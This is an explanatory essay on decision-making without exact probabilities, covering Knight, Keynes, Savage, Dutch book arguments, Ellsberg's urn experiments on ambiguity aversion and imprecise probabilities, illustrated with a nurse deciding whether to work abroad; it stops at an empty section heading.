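### Undecided or indifferent?

Whether people leave some options unranked or just value them equally is a question for experiments. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl have tried to distinguish the two in the laboratory, as have Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti. A single choice can't distinguish them, because someone who has to choose will take one option even if she can't rank them.

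Adding a dollar to one option can help show whether someone is undecided between two options. An experimenter offers her the choice with a dollar added to the first option, and later repeats it with the dollar added to the second. If she is indifferent, she should take the dollar both times, and if she clearly prefers one option, she should choose that option both times. Only someone who is undecided can reasonably choose the option without the dollar both times. People will sometimes do this through carelessness too, so the experimenter would have to show that it happens more often when the options are hard to compare.

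Indecision might also explain some habits that look irrational on the standard model. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou 2012) proposes a model of incomplete preferences that accounts for three of them. People put off choosing even when every option is acceptable, they tend to keep what they already have, and they choose an option more often when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. A decoy shouldn't sway someone who has ranked all the options, but it may give someone who hasn't a reason to choose.

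These habits are weaker evidence than the dollar test, because they have other explanations. People may delay because they hope to learn more, or keep what they have because losing it would hurt. But keeping what you have unless you prefer something else is also a good defence against money pumps. If the young man follows that rule, he never gives up the raise for the priesthood, and he refuses all four of the exploiter's offers. The drawback is that his career depends on which contract he happened to receive first.

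## Does every outcome have a probability?

Most arguments about unranked options use fair coins, whose odds nobody disputes. The nurse deciding whether to work abroad has less reliable odds. She put her chance of success at 0.7 because seven in ten of the agency's recruits were still in their jobs after a year. Her choice depended on that estimate, because the post at home scores 0.6.

But she belongs to more than one group of recruits. Suppose the agency has placed 100 nurses abroad and 70 of them stayed. Of the 20 who worked with children, 17 stayed, and of the 25 who left ageing parents behind, 10 did. She works with children and has ageing parents, so the same records support a probability of 0.7, 0.85 or 0.4 that she will stay abroad, and if it is 0.4 she should not go. Only three of the 100 were like her in both respects, which is too few to learn much from, and a group of people exactly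 like her would contain no one else.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. People can work out the odds of a die from its symmetry, and they can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. But a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory must rely on his own judgement, because there aren't enough similar cases to count. Knight called the measurable kinds risk and the third uncertainty.

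Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty to explain profit. An insurer with 10,000 houses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, can expect about ten fires and include their cost in the premiums. Risk of this sort is a cost like any other, and competition drives prices down to costs. A manufacturer can't calculate the cost of misjudging demand in this way, and Knight thought that profit came from bearing that kind of uncertainty.

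Knight thought the manufacturer does have a kind of probability to act on, though nobody can check it. The manufacturer judges that the larger factory will be profitable, then judges how likely he is to be right, and treats the resulting fraction like any other odds. When only one case is at stake, Knight writes, people act in the same way whether or not the odds can be measured.

### Probabilities without numbers

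In the same year, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities have no numerical value. He took a probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and saw no reason why all such relations should be measurable, or even possible to rank against one another. Suppose you are setting out for a walk, and the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor as likely as not. He thought it reasonable to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

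Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles one in blue morocco, which has the same leather, and one in red calf, which has the same color, but there may be no answer to which it resembles more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* to its article on imprecise probabilities reproduces Keynes's diagram. Several paths run from impossibility to certainty, and two probabilities are comparable only if you can get from one to the other by always moving toward certainty.

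The umbrella case resembles the choice between the army and the priesthood. If the barometer rose slightly, rain would be less likely than before, but you might still be unable to say whether it was less likely than not. So the chances weren't exactly even to begin with.

People sometimes need a probability even when the evidence doesn't settle one. Keynes described a 1911 lawsuit over a newspaper beauty contest, in which one of 50 finalists lost her chance to win one of 12 prizes because the organiser hadn't given her a proper opportunity to keep her appointment. An appeal judge put her average chance at about one in four. But she had come first in her district, which improved her chance by an amount nobody could state, and the final choice depended on one man's taste. Keynes thought the court had done rough justice by ignoring part of the evidence.

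### Spreading belief evenly

A person with no evidence either way might treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Keynes called this the principle of indifference, and showed that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the nurse knows nothing about the hospital abroad, and success there means staying for a year:

- If she lists two possibilities, staying and leaving, her chance of success is 1/2. That is below 0.6, so she should remain at home.
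- If she lists three, staying with a promotion, staying without one and leaving, her chance of success is 2/3, so she should go.

Her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer either list.

Quantities that vary continuously cause the same problem. Suppose all she knows about the 60-mile drive to the hospital is that it takes between one and three hours. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than two hours is 1/2. But it follows from the same information that her average speed will be between 20 and 60 miles an hour. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance of averaging more than 30, and so arriving in less than two hours, is 30/40, or 3/4. Keynes gave a version that uses volume and density, which he took from Johannes von Kries.

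Keynes tried to save the principle by applying it only to possibilities that can't be split into others of the same kind, such as the faces of a die. This doesn't help the nurse, because she can always split staying and leaving further. Knight thought that the probabilities in games of chance never depended on ignorance. When we call a coin fair, we know that there is no reason to expect heads over tails, which is more than not having found one.

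### Reading a probability from choices

Frank Ramsey in 1926, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in 1954 argued instead that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which her choices reveal. On this view, the nurse can assign a probability of 0.7 even if no fact about the hospital makes that number correct.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, imagines a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that the dollar is his only stake. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. Savage preferred this test to asking the man what he believes, since a state of mind that never affected behavior would be irrelevant to a theory of decision.

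An experimenter can put a number on how likely a person thinks an event is by comparing the event with a draw whose odds the person accepts. Suppose a colleague of the nurse has just taken a job at the hospital abroad. The nurse can choose between winning $100 if the colleague is still there in a year and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100.

1. With 50 red balls in the bag, she bets on the colleague, so her probability is above 0.5.
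2. With 90 red balls, she bets on the bag, so it is below 0.9.
3. With 60 she bets on the colleague, and with 80 on the bag.
4. With 70 she is indifferent, so her probability is 0.7.

The method assumes that such a point exists. Someone who couldn't rank the two bets anywhere between 60 and 80 red balls would not reveal one precise probability.

### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a bookmaker could guarantee that a person loses money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens. The nurse's betting rate for the event is the price, as a fraction of $100, at which she would either buy or sell the ticket.

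- Suppose her rates are 0.7 that the colleague stays and 0.4 that she leaves. The bookmaker sells her both tickets for $110. Exactly one of them pays $100, so she loses $10 whatever happens.
- Suppose her rates are 0.7 and 0.2. He buys both tickets from her for $90, and she has to pay out $100, so she again loses $10.
- Suppose she gives 0.7 to the colleague's staying, but 0.3 to staying with a promotion and 0.3 to staying without one. He sells her the ticket on staying for $70 and buys the other two from her for $60. The payouts cancel, and she has lost $10.

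Gamblers call a set of bets that makes someone lose money whatever happens a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose betting rates obey the laws of probability. By her own probabilities, every bet is worth its price on average, and so is every combination of bets. A combination that always lost money would be worth less than its price on average, so none can exist.

The nurse could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but defenders answer that the loss only reveals an inconsistency in how she values the bets. A ticket on staying and a ticket on leaving together pay $100 whatever happens, but at rates of 0.7 and 0.4 she values them at $110, which is a mistake whether or not she bets.

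A better objection is that she needn't buy and sell at the same price. Suppose she will pay up to $60 for the ticket on staying but won't sell it for less than $80, and the corresponding prices for the ticket on leaving are $20 and $40. If she buys both, she pays at most $80 and receives $100. If she sells both, she receives at least $120 and pays $100. The bookmaker can't guarantee that she loses money, although no single number describes her belief. The Dutch book argument shows that exact betting rates must obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't show that she must have exact rates.

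### What Savage's theorem shows

Savage derived probabilities without a bookmaker, from a person's preferences among acts, using bets like the one on the eggs to compare events. He got numbers by dividing the possible states of the world into many small events. Suppose the nurse is sure that a coin is fair, so that all 1,024 possible results of ten tosses are equally likely to her. If she would rather bet on her colleague's staying than on any 716 of those results, but would rather bet on any 717 of them than on her colleague's staying, her probability that the colleague will stay is between 0.699 and 0.701. With more tosses, the range narrows toward a single number.

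Savage proved that a single probability function represents the beliefs of anyone whose preferences satisfy all of his axioms, but this doesn't show that every outcome has a probability.

People's preferences need not satisfy Savage's axioms, and when the odds are unknown, many people's don't. Savage meant the axioms mainly as advice, so these violations don't refute them, but the advice is very demanding. People must rank all of Savage's acts, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, include every assignment of outcomes to states, however bizarre. One such act gives you a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Someone who doubts that people must be able to rank two careers has at least as much reason to doubt that they must rank acts that nobody could perform.

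It also doesn't follow that beliefs are just preferences between bets. A person who didn't care about any outcome wouldn't prefer one bet to another, but he might still think rain is more likely than snow. Savage's axioms exclude such a person by requiring that people prefer some acts to others.

The theorem also doesn't show that the probabilities are reasonable. Suppose one nurse thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the hospital keeps 90 per cent of its recruits and a 0.9 chance that it keeps only half, while another nurse reverses these probabilities. Both can satisfy the axioms, though they can't both be well informed. Defenders answer that evidence will bring their probabilities together. If both learn that 18 of the last 20 recruits stayed, the laws of probability raise the chance they give to the 90 per cent rate to 0.994 for the first nurse and 0.9999 for the second. This reply works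 when similar cases keep coming in, as they do for Knight's insurer, but the manufacturer may enlarge his factory only once.

### Small worlds

Savage's method needs a list of states and a list of consequences. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
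| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

In Savage's omelet example, a cook doesn't know whether the last egg is good or rotten. If he also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage divides each of those two states according to the answer, which makes four. If one choice may lead to another, Savage treats the whole plan as a single act, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is spoiled.

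Carried far enough, this means choosing today a single plan for the rest of your life, in every detail. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", and says that people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess this way. They have to confine themselves to what he calls small worlds, which leave out most of the distinctions that might matter. He had no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, on which people mostly agree.

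The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, objects that modern followers of Savage ignore this limit and treat his theory as the rational way to make any decision. *Making decisions in large worlds* distinguishes small worlds from large ones with the two proverbs that Savage used. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Savage's book only partly supports this. He ridiculed planning for everything at once, but he still thought his theory suited the smaller problems into which people divide their lives.

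Savage himself found that someone's choices in a small world can satisfy every axiom and still imply the wrong probability, because the value of a consequence like "winning $100" depends on what else is happening in her life. Suppose the nurse believes she has a 0.7 probability of succeeding abroad, and $100 would be worth 1.5 times as much to her if she failed and needed the fare home. If $100 is worth 1 to her when she succeeds, a bet that pays $100 for success is worth 0.7. A bet that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag in which a share q of the balls is red is worth q × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5) = 1.15q. She is indifferent between the bets when q is about 0.61, so an observer would conclude that her probability of success is 0.61 instead of 0.7.

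Replacing the man's eggs prevents this sort of error, and so does betting on something that makes no other difference to the person, such as the numbers drawn in a lottery. Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, but admitted that he had no practical test for it.

### Possibilities nobody thought of

Adding a state to the list works only if somebody has thought of it. Knight allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

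The nurse could add a state called "trouble abroad that I haven't thought of". Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.05 and reduces the others in proportion, to 0.665 for success and 0.285 for failure. She also has to give it a score, which is hard to do without knowing what the trouble would be. If it would be no worse than ordinary failure, which scores 0, the post abroad is worth 0.665 and she should go. If it would score −2, the post is worth 0.565 and she should stay at home.

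Defenders can reply that she can still ask how often unexpected events have upset other people's plans and how much harm they did, much as builders add a margin to their budgets for unforeseen costs. This works for ordinary surprises, but not for ones unlike anything before.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people who become aware of a new possibility should keep their old probabilities in the same ratio. If the nurse hears that the hospital might merge with another and gives this a probability of 0.1, her 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.63 and 0.27. But the news might also make her doubt that the hospital will keep its new staff even if there is no merger, and then the ratio should change.

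Long-range climate policy raises most of these problems together. A government planning a sea wall to last a century needs to know how much people will emit, how the climate will respond and what technologies will exist by then. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider criticized the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for publishing emissions scenarios without saying how likely they were. He worried that readers would guess the probabilities for themselves. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that nobody can measure the frequency of future social choices as scientists measure frequencies in nature. Both points seem right, but a reader who treats all the scenarios as equally likely is using the principle of indifference, and the result will depend on how many scenarios of each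 kind the panel wrote.

Defenders of probabilities add that a government can't avoid using them by declining to state them. Suppose an extra meter of sea wall costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage if the sea rose above the lower wall. Judged by expected cost, the extra meter is worth building only if the chance of such a rise is at least 5 per cent, so a government that leaves it out acts as if the chance were lower. As with the similar argument for putting a price on life, the decision implies only that the probability is on one side of 5 per cent. Stating a probability would still help the government to plan its other sea walls consistently.

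Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that climate experts normally supply the factual judgements for public decisions, while society or its representatives supply the values. Expected utility theory suits this division of work because it represents beliefs and values separately.

### Other people's choices

A person, unlike a storm, may behave differently because someone has predicted their behavior. Suppose one player hides a coin in her left or right hand, and the other wins it if he guesses correctly. If he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is in her left hand, he should guess left. But if she can follow his reasoning, she will put it in her right hand, and if he expects that, he should guess right. Only a probability of 1/2 is stable, because neither player can then do better by changing hands. This is a Nash equilibrium (after the mathematician John Nash), meaning that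 every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

Game theory supplies the probability here, but many games have several equilibria. In the World Poll experiment, two strangers could each give up $30, and if both did so, a climate charity received $400. Suppose each values a dollar for the charity at 20 cents, so the donation is worth $80 to her. She should give up the $30 if she thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 30/80, or 0.375, and keep it if she thinks the chance is lower. Both giving up the money and both keeping it are therefore equilibria, and she can't work out which to expect just from knowing that the other person is rational.

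Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that a player should treat the other player's choice like any other uncertainty. She should form a degree of belief from whatever she knows about people, then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Critics object that this overlooks what she knows about the other player's reasoning. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately proposed a compromise: a player may hold any belief consistent with everyone being rational and knowing that the others are. This rules out some beliefs in some games, but none in the coin game, where either hand is a sensible choice for someone with the right expectations.

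Robert Aumann got a stronger result in 1987 by assuming that players start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Savage's axioms don't support that assumption, because they let two people start with any probabilities they like.

Measuring these beliefs is also harder than measuring beliefs about eggs. If an experimenter offers a player a prize for predicting her opponent's move, the prize can change what she wants from the game, and an opponent who knows about it may move differently. Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping the prize small and secret, or by simply asking players what they expect, as the World Poll's interviewers did.

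## How do people choose when the odds are unknown?

Savage's method infers a person's probabilities from the bets she prefers, so it works only if her preferences are consistent with some set of probabilities. The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described a few simple bets for which many people's choices are not consistent with any set of probabilities.

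### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow, but you don't know how many there are of each. Someone is about to draw one ball at random, and there are four bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

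You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Ellsberg reported that people very often choose red the first time and "black or yellow" the second. Both times they pick the bet with known odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

No probabilities fit these choices. If R, B and Y are the probabilities of the three colors, and winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0, then the expected utilities of the four bets, in the order of the table, are R, B, R + Y and B + Y.

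- Preferring red to black means that R > B.
- Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that B + Y > R + Y, so B > R.

These two inequalities can't both be true. A dislike of risk doesn't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and any other scores for those two results give the same inequalities. Suspecting that the urn contains few black balls doesn't explain them either. If there are only 20 black balls, there must be 40 yellow ones, so red or yellow wins on 70 balls and black or yellow on only 60.

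Ellsberg's other example has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One contains exactly 50 of each color, and the mix in the other is unknown. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn, whichever color wins. Knight had imagined almost the same comparison and concluded that someone who didn't know the mix would have to act as if the chances were equal. People who do that have no reason to prefer either urn. According to Ellsberg, the preference persists even after people have drawn one red and one black ball from the unknown urn, though they become a little less reluctant to bet on it.

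Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking people he knew, many of them experts, how they would choose among imaginary bets. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed Savage's axioms, or said they would. Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty about it. Some people, including Savage himself, still wanted to break the axioms after thinking it over.

Ellsberg thought people choose this way because they care not only about how good the possible outcomes are and how likely they seem, but also about how much information they have about the odds and how far they can trust it. He called a lack of good information ambiguity, and economists now call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. He expected ambiguity aversion when people bet on a new president's performance or an unfamiliar opponent's tactics, but not when an American who knew nothing about cricket bet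 on which side would bat first, as long as a coin toss decided that.

### Allais and known odds

The choices that Allais described also conflict with expected utility, but the people making them know the odds. Many people choose a sure $2,400 over a gamble on $2,500, then switch to the gamble when 66 of the 100 tickets pay nothing under either option.

In both choices, the safer option gives up a 33 per cent chance of an extra $100 in return for one more percentage point of winning something. That point raises the chance of winning from 99 to 100 per cent in the first choice and from 33 to 34 per cent in the second. Under expected utility, a point is worth the same in both places. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed instead that people weight probabilities, so that changes near impossibility and near certainty count for more than changes in between. On the curve they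 estimated in 1992, the point from 99 to 100 counts for about nine points, and the point from 33 to 34 for about half a point. Someone with weights like these would take the sure money in the first choice and the riskier option in the second.

Probability weighting can't explain the pattern of choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, because a higher probability always gets a higher weight. If a person gave the three colors probabilities and then weighted them, preferring a bet on red to one on black would still imply that red was more likely than black, and preferring a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow" would still imply that black was more likely than red.

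People who choose as Allais described break von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, but they may have consistent beliefs about the odds. Ellsberg's pattern breaks a rule about belief, which is that if red is more likely than black, then red or yellow must be more likely than black or yellow. Without that rule, an observer can't infer probabilities from bets.

### How common is ambiguity aversion?

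In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) collected 40 experiments that used one of Ellsberg's urns. The share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8 to 93 per cent and averaged 56.6.

Some of those subjects may only have been breaking a tie. Someone who thinks black and yellow are equally likely expects 30 of each, so red and black look equally good to her and she might pick red just because she knows how many there are. In the studies that checked for a strict preference, the average was 51.2 per cent. In their own experiment, Oechssler and Roomets put only 9 balls of the known color, green, into an urn of 30. Someone who thought the two unknown colors equally likely would expect 10.5 of each, so she should bet on one of them instead of green. About 40 per cent of subjects still bet on green.

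Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured how strongly people prefer known odds to unknown ones in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* (2012). They used decks of red, black and white cards and varied the share of red. As that share rises, people switch from betting on black to betting on red, and from betting on black or white to betting on red or white. Anyone who thinks black and white equally likely should make both switches when a third of the cards are red. An ambiguity-averse person might switch to red at 28 per cent but stay with black or white until 40 per cent.

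Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, the theory that people treat the unknown colors as equally likely predicted choices much better than any rival, and ambiguity aversion was only "a secondary phenomenon." Oechssler and Roomets still count 45 to 64 per cent of the subjects in this experiment as ambiguity averse. Both descriptions can be right, because the aversion may often be slight. Someone who switches at 32 per cent in one case and 35 per cent in the other is mildly averse, but she is also about as close to treating the colors as equally likely as the experiment could measure.

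Many people also choose erratically. In *Ambiguity Attitudes, Framing, and Consistency*, Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues asked people essentially the same question several times and found that 28 per cent were highly inconsistent, while roughly as many were highly consistent. A preference for unknown odds was much more common among the inconsistent people, so some of it is probably random error. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, was moderate and about as common among consistent people as among the rest, which suggests that it is a real preference.

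Ambiguity aversion also varies with the kind of bet. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 participants and found it when people had a moderate chance of winning. When people faced a loss, or had only a small chance of winning, they were neutral or even preferred the unknown odds. Voorhoeve and colleagues, however, found very little difference between gains and losses. Ellsberg's original bets had chances of a third, a half and two thirds, which are in the range where aversion is most common.

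The way experimenters pay people can also hide ambiguity aversion. They often ask for several decisions and pay for one chosen at random. Suppose a subject bets on red from the unknown urn in one decision and on black from the same urn in another, and a coin toss determines which bet counts. Her chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn contains, so a person who dislikes unknown odds can bet on the unknown urn without facing them. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) found in *Randomize at your own Risk* that random payment roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion. Oechssler and Roomets avoided the problem by having each subject make only one decision.

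### Fifty investments each

Ellsberg's bets can show that someone has broken a rule, but not how far her choices in general are from expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) measures that distance using data that David Ahn and colleagues collected from 154 people and published in 2014.

Each person made 50 investment decisions, dividing a budget among three securities each time. Each security paid out in a different one of three states, only one of which would occur. One state had a known probability of a third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds, as in Ellsberg's urn. Prices changed with every decision. A person could avoid the unknown odds by buying equal amounts of the two securities that depended on them, since she would then receive the same sum in either of those states. One subject did almost exactly this throughout.

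Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over 50 decisions, so Dembo and colleagues scored each person's consistency with an index developed by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a shopper spends $100 on basket A when basket B would have cost $95, and later spends $100 on basket B when basket A would have cost $90. The purchases conflict because each suggests that she prefers the basket she bought. The conflict disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 95 per cent of what she spent, because her first purchase then no longer shows that she prefers A to B. Her score is 0.95, meaning that she may have wasted up to 5 per cent of her budget through inconsistency.

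The researchers can also calculate how much of each budget they have to ignore before a person's choices fit a theory. Someone might score 0.95 for having some utility function and 0.8 for maximising expected utility. The choices of only 20 of the 154 people fitted some utility function perfectly, and nobody's fitted expected utility perfectly.

Under the "equal odds" theory, people treat all three states as equally likely but may still depart from expected utility, for example by weighting probabilities. Under the "worst case" theory, they give the known state a weight of one third and split the other two thirds unevenly between the worse and the better of the two uncertain results. An ambiguity-averse person might give the worse result a weight of 0.40 and the better one 0.27. An even split gives ordinary expected utility. The broadest theory in the table covers both, and requires only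 that people treat the two uncertain states alike and respect the known odds. The table shows the percentage of people who score above each level.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Equal odds | 66.2 | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| Worst case | 70.8 | 39.6 | 15.6 |
| Better of equal odds and worst case | 74.0 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Broadest theory | 83.1 | 68.2 | 38.3 |

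Using whichever of the two theories fits each person better raises the share of people above 0.9 from 28.6 to 50.0 per cent. Ambiguity aversion does not explain all of this increase, since the worst-case theory fitted 66 people better, the equal-odds theory fitted 69 better, and the two tied for 19. The improvements were also modest, about 2.7 per cent of the budget for the median person, and the best-fitting weights usually favored the worse result only slightly.

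Some of the improvement is automatic, because a looser theory always fits at least as well. To check how much flexibility alone could improve the fit, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who treated the odds as equal but made random errors, and matched them with real subjects of similar consistency. Moving to the broadest theory raised the real subjects' scores more than the simulated ones', so random error doesn't explain all of the improvement.

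Another 168 people made the same kind of decisions knowing that every state had a probability of a third. The expected-utility scores were about the same in both groups, but the groups departed from expected utility for different reasons. When people knew the odds, most of the shortfall came from choices that contradicted each other or were plainly worse than an available alternative, which no sensible theory can fit. The part that other theories could account for was about a fifth as large. When some odds were unknown, the two parts were about equal on average, and for 80 of the 154 people the part that the broadest theory could account for was larger.

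### Asking for disbelief

All of these experiments infer people's beliefs from their choices. In *What I Disbelieve* (October 2026), Go and Anderson instead asked people about their beliefs directly. They used a scale from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, on which 0 means no disbelief in a statement, higher numbers mean stronger disbelief, and infinity means that the person thinks the statement is impossible.

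In one study, 209 students read a description of Ellsberg's urn and ranked how much they disbelieved that the ball would be red, black, red or yellow, and black or yellow. Only 6.4 per cent matched Ellsberg's pattern, finding red easier to believe than black, and black or yellow easier to believe than red or yellow. About 41 per cent ranked red and black equally and also ranked the two combinations equally. Another 290 students ranked the outcomes and then chose between the bets. By their ranks, 8.6 per cent were ambiguity averse, but by their first bets, 49 per cent were.

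Go and Anderson suggest that ambiguity aversion may come from betting rather than from what people believe. Their result is close to Ellsberg's view, which was that people are less willing to rely on their estimate for black, not that they think black is less likely than red. Someone who considers red and black equally likely but bets on red fits that description well.

A simpler explanation also fits her. Ranks allow ties but a single bet does not, so a student who doesn't care which color she bets on may pick the one whose number she knows. When the students made each bet four times, so that they could show indifference by splitting their choices, the combined share with Ellsberg's pattern fell to 1.4 per cent. However, the bets were imaginary, and the ranking involved no money. The students' ranks also barely predicted their bets, which could mean that people don't bet according to their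 beliefs, or just that the ranks are a poor guide to what people would act on.

### Suspicion, complexity and missing information

People may avoid betting on a color when they don't know how many balls are that color, because they suspect that the experimenter put in very few to save money. A fixed belief about the urn's contents can't explain both of Ellsberg's choices this way, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. Suspicion can explain both choices if people consider each pair of bets separately, or think that someone might change the contents after they choose.

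Oechssler and Roomets tested whether suspicion of a rigged urn makes people prefer known odds by using an urn that nobody could rig. Students hammered nails into a board without knowing what it was for, and the experimenters then fitted it into a machine. Bouncy balls dropped in at the top would hit the nails and land in black or white bags, and the numbers in the bags would decide how many blue and yellow marbles went into the urn. Even the experimenters couldn't predict the mix. If suspicion were the main cause, fewer people should have bet on green, the known color, after seeing the machine. But 45.5 per cent of the 121 students who saw it bet on green, against 37.7 per cent of the 53 who were simply told that the mix was unknown. The difference could easily be luck, but it is the opposite of what suspicion would produce.

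Complexity is a better candidate. In 2007 Yoram Halevy asked people to put a price on bets on four urns of ten red and black balls:

- One contained five balls of each color.
- One contained an unknown mix.
- For another, someone drew a number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, to decide how many balls were red.
- The last was equally likely to contain ten red balls or ten black ones.

Halevy had people price bets on drawing red from four urns. One had a known five–five mix, one had an unknown mix, and two were compound lotteries, in which one random draw decides the odds of the next. All but the unknown urn gave an even chance of red. People who priced the compound lotteries the same as the five–five urn generally priced the unknown urn the same too, and those who marked down the unknown urn generally priced the compound ones differently as well. Since no information was missing from the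 compound urns, some people who seem to dislike missing information may instead dislike, or mishandle, odds that come in two stages.

The result doesn't show which habit causes the other. People might see the unknown urn as a compound lottery and fail to work out its overall odds, or they might feel as uneasy about a draw that decides the odds as about odds nobody has told them. Confusion alone seems an unlikely explanation, because it should make people's choices contradict each other more often when the odds are unknown. Dembo and colleagues found no such increase. Voorhoeve and colleagues also found that making the ambiguity easier to recognize had little effect.

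Some people seem to object to the missing information itself. Oechssler and Roomets asked their subjects to explain their bets, and all 48 who wrote that green was safer had bet on it. In the two groups where equal odds for the unknown colors favored betting against green, 67 subjects wrote that those colors were equally likely, and 56 of them bet against green. Subjects gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may be partly excuses, but they closely match the choices. Halevy concluded that no single model explained everyone, and the even split between the theories that Dembo and colleagues tested suggests the same.

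Ambiguity aversion also seems to depend on comparison. Binmore and colleagues note that earlier studies found it stronger when people saw the unknown odds beside known ones than when they judged the unknown odds alone. The nurse knows her post at home well, so the uncertainty about the post abroad may bother her more than it would if she were choosing between two foreign hospitals.

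## Is it rational to act without exact probabilities?

Many people avoid unknown odds, but that doesn't show whether they are making a mistake. On Savage's view they are, because no probabilities fit their choices. Other theorists reply that the evidence sometimes supports no exact probability, and that a rational person's beliefs should then be inexact too.

### Three tennis matches

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin made this argument with an example about a Miss Julie, who has the chance to bet on three tennis matches:

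- In match A, she knows both players well and expects an even contest that luck will decide.
- In match B, she knows nothing about either player.
- In match C, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other is a beginner, but not which is which.

In Gärdenfors and Sahlin's example, Julie has no reason to favor either player in any match, so any exact probability she gave a player of winning would have to be 0.5. But she knows far more about match A than about match B, and they think it reasonable for her to bet on A and decline the others.

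A defender of exact probabilities can answer that new evidence would change Julie's three beliefs differently. If one player wins the first set easily, she should become slightly more confident in that player in match A and nearly certain in match C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) accepts this but notes that the difference gives her no reason to prefer betting on match A. Her expected winnings depend only on her current probability, which is 0.5 in every match.

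The alternative is to represent her belief by a set of probability functions, much as a set of utility functions can represent someone who leaves options unranked. For match A, every function in the set gives each player 0.5. For match B, the functions might give the first player anything from 0.1 to 0.9. For match C, some might give the first player 0.05 and the others 0.95. The set contains more information than a separate range for each player, because any function that gives one player 0.3 gives the other 0.7. When Julie learns something, she updates each function in the usual way.

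The set of probabilities must not be too wide, or evidence cannot narrow it. Suppose a hospital keeps either 90 per cent of its recruits or half of them, and the nurse learns that 18 of the last 20 stayed. If her probability for the higher rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, it now ranges from 0.94 to almost 1. But if it ranged from 0 to 1, it still does, because no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1. For practical problems, the statistician Peter Walley therefore recommended very wide ranges rather than total ignorance, which is the full range from 0 to 1.

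Critics also ask why the ends of a range should be exact if a single number shouldn't be. If the nurse can't justify 0.7, she probably can't justify a range of exactly 0.4 to 0.85 either. The encyclopedia answers that every model of belief simplifies, and that theorists should add only as much detail as they need. That is fair, but a defender of exact probabilities can say the same about a single number. The case for ranges therefore depends on whether the extra detail leads to better choices.

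### Three rules for Ellsberg's bets

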